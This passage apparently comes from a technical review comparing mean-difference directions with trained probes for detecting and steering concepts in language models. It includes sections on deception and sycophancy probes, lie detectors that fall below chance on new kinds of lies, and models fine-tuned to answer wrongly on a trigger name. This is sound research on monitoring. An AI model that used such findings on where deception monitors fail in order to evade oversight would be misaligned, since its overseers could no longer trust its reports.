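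*Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li and colleagues, gave the first evidence that directions that detect a concept well steer poorly. It compared three directions for shifting attention-head activations to make a model more truthful: the weights of a logistic probe, the difference of means, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses no labels and searches for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the difference of means steered much better than the other two.

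In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared several estimators with a direction trained directly on the results of interventions. The trained direction serves as a reference point, because even the best of the estimators may fall well short of what one direction can achieve. Emneby and colleagues later used the same kind of reference to judge ridge regression.

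Marks and Tegmark tested both detection and steering on simple statements. They fitted logistic probes, mean differences and CCS to statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, sometimes adding the opposite statements ("is not in", "is smaller than"). They also used a training set of text ending in a likely or an unlikely word, instead of factual statements.

The detection test measured how accurately each probe classified other kinds of statements, including translations, negations and claims about companies. The mean difference did worse than the other two methods in LLaMA-2-7B, but about as well in the 13B and 70B models. In those two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever method was used.

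To test steering, they changed the activations at the end of a translation statement and asked the model to label it TRUE or FALSE. None of the training sets contained translations. The table gives the normalised indirect effect (NIE) of the logistic probe, then of the mean difference. An NIE of 1 means that steering closes the whole gap between true and false statements.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
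|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

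The mean difference has the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that use factual statements, even though the probes classify translations with very similar accuracy. The gap is widest in the 13B model. Both directions make the 70B model treat true statements as false almost completely, so that column is of little use for comparing them.

The class-gap rule may explain part of the difference. In the first entry, the logistic probe has an effect of 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77. If, as before, only the push along the mean difference counts and the effect is proportional to it, this ratio implies a cosine of about 0.41 between the two directions. At equal length, the logistic probe would then have had an effect of about 0.32, still less than half that of the mean difference.

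Training sets that produced more accurate probes did not always produce better steering either. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on translations. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this. They were also surprised by how well the direction from likely and unlikely text steered. Among the translations, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a direction for probable text could easily change whether the model labels a statement true. A test on statements where truth and probability are only weakly correlated would be more informative.

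Later comparisons mostly agreed, including Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, though the first principal component was slightly better at removing watermarks in SWORDBENCH.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

These studies compared separate estimators, so they could not show whether a direction between a probe and the mean difference steers better than both. Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 penalties λ in the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, plus the mean difference. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

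For truthfulness, they estimated the directions from 2,944 answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested detection on 2,938 answers to other questions. For sentiment, they used 1,000 Yelp reviews for estimation and another 1,000 for testing. They steered with each direction at six strengths, then interpolated to find the strength that gave the chosen side effect. At small strengths, the side effect grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated using the square root of the side effect.

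Detection was best when the penalty λ was near τ, the average within-class variance. The AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Detection was worse with smaller penalties.

The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the penalties whose results were within one standard error of the best, too close for the data to distinguish. The last three columns give steering effects relative to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker chose the penalty on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

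| | Best for detection | Best for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at chosen penalty | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthfulness:** Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| **Sentiment:** Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

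The ranges for detection and steering do not overlap in any row. For truthfulness, directions that detect well steer weakly, and the mean difference is about as good as any direction in the family. At penalties up to about 0.1τ, steering had almost no effect on truthfulness.

For sentiment, the good detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. The rule for equalising strength matters most here, because an intermediate direction can gain by disturbing neutral text less. But when Sadeghi and Becker varied the side-effect limit from a quarter to four times its main value, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in all six cases.

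The effects were modest. At the main limit, steering with the mean difference raised the log-likelihood margin of the true answer over the best false one by 0.33 in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and 1.8. A change of this size may not change which answer the model gives.

Gemma gives the clearest example of a direction that detects a concept poorly but steers well. Its mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness, close to chance, but raised the margin by 0.56, more than Llama's did. Sadeghi and Becker think most of the vector's length lies along directions unrelated to the concept, like the outlier coordinate in the previous section.

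### Does only the push along the mean difference count?

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the part of a push at right angles to the mean difference has no effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested this assumption. If it is right, the effect of a direction w relative to the mean difference should be

(strength allowed for w / strength allowed for Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ),

where both strengths give the same side effect. The prediction uses only the cosines and the disturbance on neutral text. At the detector end, the side-effect limit allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for the mean difference. This is too little to make up for cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, so the formula predicts weak steering there.

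Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, and the formula placed the best steering region correctly in all six cases. But any smooth curve that rises in the right place would have a high correlation. The sizes are a harder test:

| | Predicted at τ | Measured at τ | Predicted at 100τ | Measured at 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthfulness:** Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
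| Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| **Sentiment:** Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

The assumption works well for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen once the penalty is large. For sentiment, the measured effects are larger than predicted in every model, so part of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also steer the model. In Gemma, the effects are larger than predicted for both concepts, which fits the idea that its mean difference contains a long component that doesn't contribute to steering but lowers the cosine between the mean difference and every other direction.

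### How stable the intermediate optimum is

Much of the gain for sentiment came from a mismatch between the probe's texts and the steering prompts. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the gain of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect of the directions at λ = τ also fell, from 76% to 100% of the mean difference's effect down to 22% to 54%.

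One possible reason is that the mean difference from full reviews matched the steered activations poorly, so a covariance correction could improve it. The control doesn't isolate that reason, because it also shortened the texts used for estimation.

In the matched comparison for truthfulness in Gemma, the intermediate direction's large advantage comes mainly from a drop in the mean difference's effect. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut that effect from 0.56 to 0.19, while the chosen intermediate direction reached 0.39. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

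Directions on the mean-difference side also steered better at other depths. In a sweep over ten layers per model with fewer penalties, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Intermediate directions beat the mean difference for sentiment at every layer where the mean difference worked, but for truthfulness they did so at only some layers.

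The sweep also shows that a layer can be good for detection but nearly useless for steering. In Llama, the best detector of truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering with the mean difference raised the answer margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28, even though the permitted side effect was larger there.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it, which keeps their length fixed. In the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen level of side effect, the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. An intermediate direction now beat the mean difference for truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. Those gains are hard to interpret because the method rotates only activations that are sufficiently misaligned with the direction, and for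 the intermediate directions it did so more often on the test questions than on the neutral text used to set the limit.

### A third concept, and transfer between models

The separation was weaker for a third concept, "unknown", which Sadeghi and Becker used to make models say "I don't know". The positive class was trivia questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. They measured how many uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers the model seldom repeated, became abstentions. In Llama, the mean difference converted 44% of these errors and the best detector 32%. In Qwen the figures were 30% and 28%, and in Gemma both were 18%. A random direction with the same side effect converted 7% in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 1% in Gemma.

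The penalties chosen for detecting "unknown" were between 3τ and 32τ, so these detectors were closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness detectors were. The positive class also consisted mostly of questions on which the model would abstain anyway, so the direction may represent abstention more than a lack of knowledge.

Sadeghi and Becker then moved directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The map transforms a displacement directly, but a probe has to be transformed by the transpose of the reverse map, consistent with Yao and colleagues' rule for changes of coordinates. Steering worked better with the displacement rule than with the probe rule in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

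Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The probes kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, AUROC changes little near its maximum. When probe performance was measured by the gap between the two classes' scores instead, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was the larger share in nine combinations. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

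### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the same split appears for behaviours that matter for safety. They compared the mean difference with a logistic probe in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging over the relevant tokens for both. They also tested an attention probe, which learns a weight for each token together with a logistic classifier. For each behaviour, they steered at five neighbouring layers and varied the strength from −2 to 2 class gaps.

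The mean difference steered best for deception and awareness of high stakes, as measured by the NIE, which is based on the model's own report. On conversations from a data set unlike the training data, steering towards "high stakes" by twice the gap between the classes gave an NIE of 1.34 with the mean difference, 0.68 with the attention probe and 0.32 with the logistic probe. But the logistic probe was the best detector on these conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737 for the mean difference.

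The evidence for deception is less clear. When a character in a role-play had a reason to lie, the logistic probe detected deception best, but with an AUROC of only 0.706. When steering by two class gaps, the mean difference had an NIE of 0.35 and the attention probe 0.21. On another test set, AI Liar, the mean difference detected best (AUROC 0.992) and steered best, but its NIE was only 0.05. The logistic probe had an NIE of −0.09, so it steered slightly in the wrong direction. AI Liar is weak evidence about steering because it has only 54 examples and the effects are so small.

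The class-gap rule favours the mean difference. As Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge, so does their use of the mean difference to choose which layers to steer. For high stakes and sycophancy, the best layers for steering (6–10) were well before the best layers for detection (20 and 19, respectively).

The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. A mean difference taken from the last token alone detected it best on new data, with an AUROC of 0.879, while the attention probe steered best as measured by self-report. In the test domain, arithmetic claims, the attention probe raised the NIE steadily to 0.77. With the mean difference, the NIE fell to −0.92 at one class gap before recovering at two. With the ordinary logistic probe, it stayed within 0.07 of zero.

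Bajwa and Poesio suggest that pooling caused the reversal. Their sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the difference. The attention probe could learn to give the answer tokens more weight. The ordinary logistic probe is the same kind of classifier without the learned weighting, and it failed, which supports this explanation. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token mean difference, which would have been the most direct test.

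Tokens with identical activations in both classes shorten the mean difference without changing its direction, so dilution alone is not a complete explanation. A confound may also have changed the direction. Every sycophantic reply follows a false claim by the user, but 29% of the honest replies agree with a true claim. The template tokens come after the claim, so their activations could contain information about whether it was false. Averaging over a dozen tokens would then include the difference between true and false claims many times, while the model's choice to agree or disagree appears in only one or two of them.

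### When self-report and behaviour disagree

The reversal for sycophancy also depends on measuring the model's self-report. Bajwa and Poesio had another language model score the steered model's text from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. At a strength of one class gap, where the mean difference had its NIE of −0.92, it raised the sycophancy score on arithmetic claims from about 1 to 9.42, though coherence fell to 4.17. The other two directions hardly changed the sycophancy score.

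For the other behaviours, the two tests disagreed in the opposite direction. Steering changed how the model classified conversations about high stakes, but on the new data set the judge's score for the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the score never changed by more than 1.4 points. One reason may be that the NIE test applies steering to a finished text and has the model answer a question about it, whereas a reply written under steering also depends on the scenario and how the model usually responds. Each score averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

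A researcher who wants to change what a model writes should therefore test a direction on generated text, even if the direction has a high NIE. The multiple-choice margins and word odds in Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments have a similar limitation.

### Conflicting instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a logistic probe isn't always a poor steering direction. The paper studies prompts in which the developer's system instruction and the user's instruction contradict each other, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain English". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the system instruction in only about 10% of these conflicts.

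They first tried to predict which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow, using its activations from before it began its reply. Balanced accuracy at each method's best layer was 0.97 for the whitened mean difference (the discriminant direction), 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the plain mean difference. A classifier given only the type and wording of the conflict reached 0.80, so the plain mean difference added almost nothing to that information.

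For steering, they used four of the 41 conflicts and counted how often the model followed the system instruction, leaving out broken text. This exclusion was necessary. One setting appeared to reach 28% compliance, but 98% of its replies were repetition loops. All the directions below come from layer 12:

| Direction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No steering | 13% |
| Whitened mean difference | 16% |
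| Logistic probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 53% |

The whitened mean difference separated the classes best on the same four conflicts, but it barely steered the model. The average of the four probes steered better than any single probe. Averaging could help because each probe mixes a shared signal with details of its own conflict. If each probe had a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction and the remaining parts were orthogonal to each other, the average of the four would have a cosine of about 0.76 with that direction. One probe trained on all the conflicts also steered less well than the average. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts with the largest activation differences dominating its weights.

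It is not surprising that the whitened direction failed, since they added only 0.000001 to the variances before inverting the covariance. In a nearby layer of the same model, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01. This penalty would therefore be around 0.0001τ, well below the range in which Sadeghi and Becker found useful steering. The whitened direction's absolute cosine with the mean difference also averaged only 0.022 across layers, not much more than unrelated vectors would have.

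The pushes were also far stronger than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Activations at that depth had a length of about 10, so a strength of 7 adds a vector about 70% as long as the activation, compared with 10% in their main setting for Llama. When the system instruction required the present tense, steered replies sometimes switched to the future tense, and the automatic check wrongly counted them as successes because they contained no past-tense verbs. Steering had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order.

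Balp-Straffon and colleagues showed that an average of probes can steer better than a nearly unregularised discriminant. They did not steer with the plain mean difference, so it is unclear whether it, or an average of four mean differences, would have worked better still.

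## Which directions detect best, and which survive a change of data

People who recommend the mean difference as a detector often claim both that it works as well as a trained probe on data like the training data and that it loses less accuracy when the data change. These claims need separate evidence, because a direction can match a trained probe on familiar data and still fail on new data. A detector that loses less accuracy can also remain the less accurate one. For example, a probe whose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 loses more than one whose AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but it still detects better on the new data.

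### A tie over 500 concepts

The best evidence that the mean difference can match a trained probe comes from the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It estimated directions for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The training texts for each concept were 72 answers by GPT-4o-mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary answers by the Gemma model to separately chosen instructions, so the examples were not paired. The table gives averages over the four layers. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is the same measure of concept, fluency and relevance that Xenos and colleagues used.

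| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Reading vector (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three detectors did not differ significantly, and their order depended on the layer. In the 9B model, the mean difference scored higher than the linear probe at layer 20 (0.955 compared with 0.933) but lower at layer 31 (0.921 compared with 0.942). When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to ordinary use, the mean difference had a higher F1 score than the probe at all four layers (0.71–0.79 compared with 0.68–0.73).

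The two methods based on principal components did badly, as expected from the algebra. The PCA direction was computed from the centred positive examples alone, so it did not use the difference between the classes. The reading vectors were computed from random pairs, which halves the concept's contribution. These scores are weak evidence of how PCA would perform on well-matched, labelled pairs.

The linear probe steered worst of the five, though it detected as well as any. With ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues trained a single direction to detect the concept and, at the same time, to make the model write the positive answers. This direction detected about as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference. A written prompt steered better than any direction, with a score of 0.894.

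The tie in detection may partly reflect an easy test. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone could detect most of the concepts. A different model also wrote each class of the training data, so a direction could pick up the writer's style. Wu and colleagues partly tested for this by adding harder negatives to the evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, this could be a passage about a bank that lends money.

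### Why trained probes win in other comparisons

Trained or covariance-corrected probes clearly beat the difference of means in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, and a well-tuned logistic probe did so in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Several differences in design could explain why these results disagree with AxBench.

One possible explanation is the number of examples. A probe can subtract nuisance variation only after learning its pattern, and 144 texts give it little to learn from. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 answers for truthfulness. Wu and colleagues trained their probe on individual tokens, which gives many more activations, but tokens from the same text share its topic and style, so they amount to far fewer independent examples. Refitting both directions on growing subsets of one data set would test this explanation. If it is right, the probe's lead should grow with the number of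 texts.

Pooling can also hide a difference between estimators. For a linear probe, averaging the scores of a text's tokens is the same as scoring the average activation, and averaging removes variation that differs from token to token. Suppose every token in a text carries the same concept signal as in the two-dimensional example, while its nuisance value and noise are independent of the other tokens'. Then the AUROCs are:

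| Tokens averaged | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

When scores are averaged over 20 tokens, both directions are close to perfect, so the comparison no longer separates them. The effect is smaller in practice because real tokens are not independent. Taking the maximum score instead could have the opposite effect, because a single token with an extreme nuisance value can decide the result. Wu and colleagues describe their pooling as a maximum in one place and an average in another, so it is unclear which applies to their scores.

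A heavily penalised logistic probe points almost along the mean difference, so if the two detect a concept equally well, that may only be because they found the same direction. Reporting the cosine between the directions, or repeating the comparison with a much smaller penalty, would settle this.

### When the nuisance variation changes

A trained probe may lose its advantage on new data because it has learned a correction that no longer applies. In the two-dimensional example, the nuisance feature moves activations up and to the right. The discriminant (1.352, −0.864) estimates the nuisance value from the vertical coordinate and subtracts it from the horizontal one.

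Now suppose that in the test data the nuisance feature moves activations down and to the right instead, along (0.6, −0.8), with the same variance of 9. The class means stay at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The test covariance is

| | horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|
| **horizontal** | 4.24 | −4.32 |
| **vertical** | −4.32 | 6.76 |

Only the sign of the covariance between the two coordinates has changed. We get the AUROC on the test data by putting the old probe w and the new covariance Σ_test into the same formula.

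For the discriminant, w·Δμ is still 2.704, but wᵀΣ_test w rises from 2.704 to 22.89, because the probe now adds the nuisance to the score instead of subtracting it. Its AUROC is Φ(2.704/√45.78) = Φ(0.40) ≈ 0.66. The mean difference ignores the vertical coordinate, so its AUROC stays at 0.75. A discriminant fitted to the new data would reach 0.88 again, so the new data still contain the information about the concept.

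The table compares this case with some milder changes. The angle is measured from the concept axis to the nuisance direction in the test data. In the training data, this angle is 53°.

| Nuisance in the test data | Mean difference | Old discriminant | Refitted discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 53° | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 70° | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Vertical, 90° | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
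| Sign reversed, −53° | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Absent | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Turning the nuisance direction by only 17 degrees removes the discriminant's whole lead. More surprisingly, the last row shows that when the nuisance is removed altogether, the problem gets easier but the old discriminant does worse than the mean difference. Its weight on the vertical coordinate served to subtract the nuisance, and now only adds noise.

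Adding a penalty makes the direction somewhat less accurate on the training distribution but reduces the drop in performance when the data change. With λ equal to τ, the average within-class variance, the regularised direction has an AUROC of 0.84 on the training distribution and 0.69 when the sign reverses.

The mean difference is the safer choice in these cases, which all change how the nuisance feature varies within each class. The discriminant is safer when the feature's average differs between the classes in training and this difference then disappears. In the earlier example, where text length was a confound, the AUROC of the mean difference fell from 0.79 to 0.68 once length no longer differed between the classes. The AUROC of the discriminant fitted to the same confounded data fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, because the discriminant gives little weight to a feature that varies so much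 within each class.

Researchers can partly check for a change in covariance without new labels by comparing the variance of each direction's scores on the old and new data. When the sign reverses in the example, the total variance of the discriminant's scores rises more than fivefold, while that of the mean difference's scores stays the same. A jump like this suggests that the probe's correction no longer works.

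### Comparing two probes in terms of the new data

The cosine between two probes does not reliably predict whether one can replace the other. In the table above, refitting the discriminant gives the horizontal direction whether the nuisance is vertical or absent. The old discriminant has a cosine of 0.84 with that direction, but its AUROC is 0.73 when the nuisance is vertical and 0.88 when it is absent.

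Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that takes the test data into account. For two probes u and v it is

uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv),

where M is the total covariance of the test data. A difference between the probes now counts in proportion to how much the test activations vary along it. In the example, the measure is 0.57 when the nuisance is vertical and 0.91 when it is absent, so it puts the two cases in the right order.

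Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on one data set and tested them on others, using 24 data sets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks in three models. The weighted cosine between the old probe and one trained on the new data explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness, with 98% explained by the weighted cosine and 56% by the ordinary one. It attributes the gap to the activations varying along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Differences between probes in the remaining dimensions changed the ordinary cosine but hardly affected the scores.

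Ying and colleagues also prove that the relationship should be nearly linear if the scores within each class are Gaussian, the classes are balanced and far apart, and the reference probe is close to the discriminant for the new data. The share explained fell to 79% when the reference was a mean difference. The method needs labelled examples from the new data, and the same examples can be used to measure the AUROC directly, so the method is more useful for explaining why a probe failed than for predicting whether it will fail.

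### Models trained to give wrong answers

An early test of whether probes survive a change of data used models trained to make mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, with "Bob" in the prompt, they accepted a sum as true if its first digit was one too high. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

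Mallen and colleagues trained each probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's wrong answer, whereas one that had found the model's knowledge of the right answer would still give that. They measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor was an average AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Some probes used the activation at the end of the question. Others used two activations joined into one input, one from after each possible answer.

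| Probe | End of question | After both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | – |
| First principal component of differences | – | 0.54 |

The logistic probes and mean differences performed about equally well. The best method scored 0.75 and the plain mean difference 0.69, but these scores are fractions of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, which is only 0.34, so the lead is about 0.02 in AUROC. Which method did better also depended on the task. With the activation at the end of the question, the mean difference was ahead on all five arithmetic tasks, with the largest leads in addition (0.87 to 0.74) and subtraction (0.68 to 0.51). Logistic regression was ahead in judging whether one sentence implies another (0.83 to 0.65) and in classifying sentiment (0.82 to 0.74). The principal component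 scored lower, which is a reasonable trade-off because it needed labels only to fix its sign.

Linear discriminant analysis did worst of the methods that use labels. Similarly, a commenter on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that it improves accuracy on data like the training data but generalises worse than the mean difference. Either a change in covariance or sampling error could explain both observations. Mallen and colleagues trained on at most 4,000 examples, and activations in one of their models, Llama-2-7B, have 4,096 dimensions. An unpenalised discriminant is least reliable when these two numbers are close. Refitting it with a penalty would show which explanation is right.

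### Negation and question answering

The choice of estimator also seems to matter less in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean difference, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. The researchers trained each on plain statements about six topics, such as which country a city is in, and tested it on the negated versions.

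None of the four probes worked on any topic in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B they worked on four topics, and in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all six. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between the four were negligible. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar pattern, with the mean difference falling behind only in their smallest model. Bao and colleagues conclude that detection is limited by how consistently a model represents truth, rather than by the probe. However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that works on a topic by their criterion may still detect poorly.

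The estimators differed again when the form of the data changed more. Bao and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on statements and tested them on exam and trivia questions, each combined with a proposed answer. The support vector machine had the highest AUROC and the best-calibrated probabilities. They suggest that it identifies the geometry of the truth direction more accurately. Their setting for the support vector machine may also have helped. It makes at least half of the training examples support vectors, so single examples influence the direction much less than they influence the strict maximum-margin direction.

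Clean training data can matter more than a close match with the test data. Probes trained on exam questions generally had a lower AUROC on other exam questions than probes trained on the simple statements. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, with 50 questions sampled from each, so they probably contain far more nuisance variation than one-sentence facts.

### Other kinds of lies

A change of data can badly affect every estimator, as deception detectors show. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No" and used a probe to read the activation there. They reported near-perfect results. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe of this type on one collection of lies and tested it on four others. Its average AUROC in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B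 was 0.41, below chance.

The other probes hardly did better. Moustafa and colleagues trained them on direct fabrications and tested them on situations that call for other kinds of lies. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression, then of the mean difference, at two depths in the same model.

| Type of lie in the test | A fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
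| Claiming a false identity | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.44 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.19 |

Logistic regression has the higher average (0.47 versus 0.41), but nearly all of its lead comes from false identities. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests. Probes trained on half of each test set, using the activations after the follow-up question, reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 1.00 on the other half, so those activations mostly contained the information needed.

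A change in covariance alone cannot explain the scores below 0.2. In the Gaussian formula, it can push the AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it, as long as w·Δμ stays positive. An AUROC of 0.14 means that lies now usually score lower than honest answers, so the difference between the class means must have changed sign along the probe. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A confound is a simpler explanation. Denying such knowledge sounds much like refusing a request, and if refusals resembled the honest answers in training, the probe would score the denials as honest.

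The discriminant can be more vulnerable to such a change than the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant points 33 degrees away from the concept axis. If the displacement between the classes rotates away from the discriminant, the discriminant falls below chance after 57 degrees and the mean difference after 90. If the displacement rotates towards the discriminant, the discriminant stays above chance through a larger rotation than the mean difference does.

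*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar instability for a direction made from a single pair of answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the difference between the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?". They chose the direction's sign based on their experimental results, and it is the opposite of what one would expect. This direction's scores in the stress tests range from 0 to 0.956. A direction whose sign depends on which data set the researcher tried first is unlikely to represent deception in general.

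Even adding background text to a prompt can change the direction of the displacement between true and false responses. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took the difference between the activations for a true and a false response to the same statement, first without and then with a relevant passage. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers and became much more similar, though never identical, in the middle layers. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The reported angles are averages over individual statements, and details specific to each statement make them larger than the angle between two averaged directions would be. A truth direction estimated without context is therefore most likely to carry over to prompts with context in the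 middle layers, and least likely to do so when the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

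## Why the mean difference often steers better: the proposed explanations

A probe can detect a concept better than the mean difference and still steer worse. Explaining this requires an assumption about how later layers respond to an activation h. The simplest assumption is a linear readout, where the response depends on a score β·h + α for some direction β that the researcher doesn't know. Adding a vector v to the activation then changes the score by v·β.

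### The worst-case theorem

Nora Belrose, in a post on the blog of the research organisation EleutherAI, starts from the possibility that the model's concept isn't quite the researcher's. Labels for truth may contain human misconceptions, or the model may use a related concept instead. Belrose therefore looks for the push that works best when β is unknown, assuming only that the model's readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant does. The theorem needs three definitions:

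- The trivially attainable loss is the lowest expected loss of any predictor that gives every example the same score.
- A linear predictor is admissible if its expected loss is strictly below the trivially attainable loss.
- A loss is monotonic if raising the score never increases the loss on a positive example and never decreases it on a negative one. The logistic loss is monotonic and also convex.

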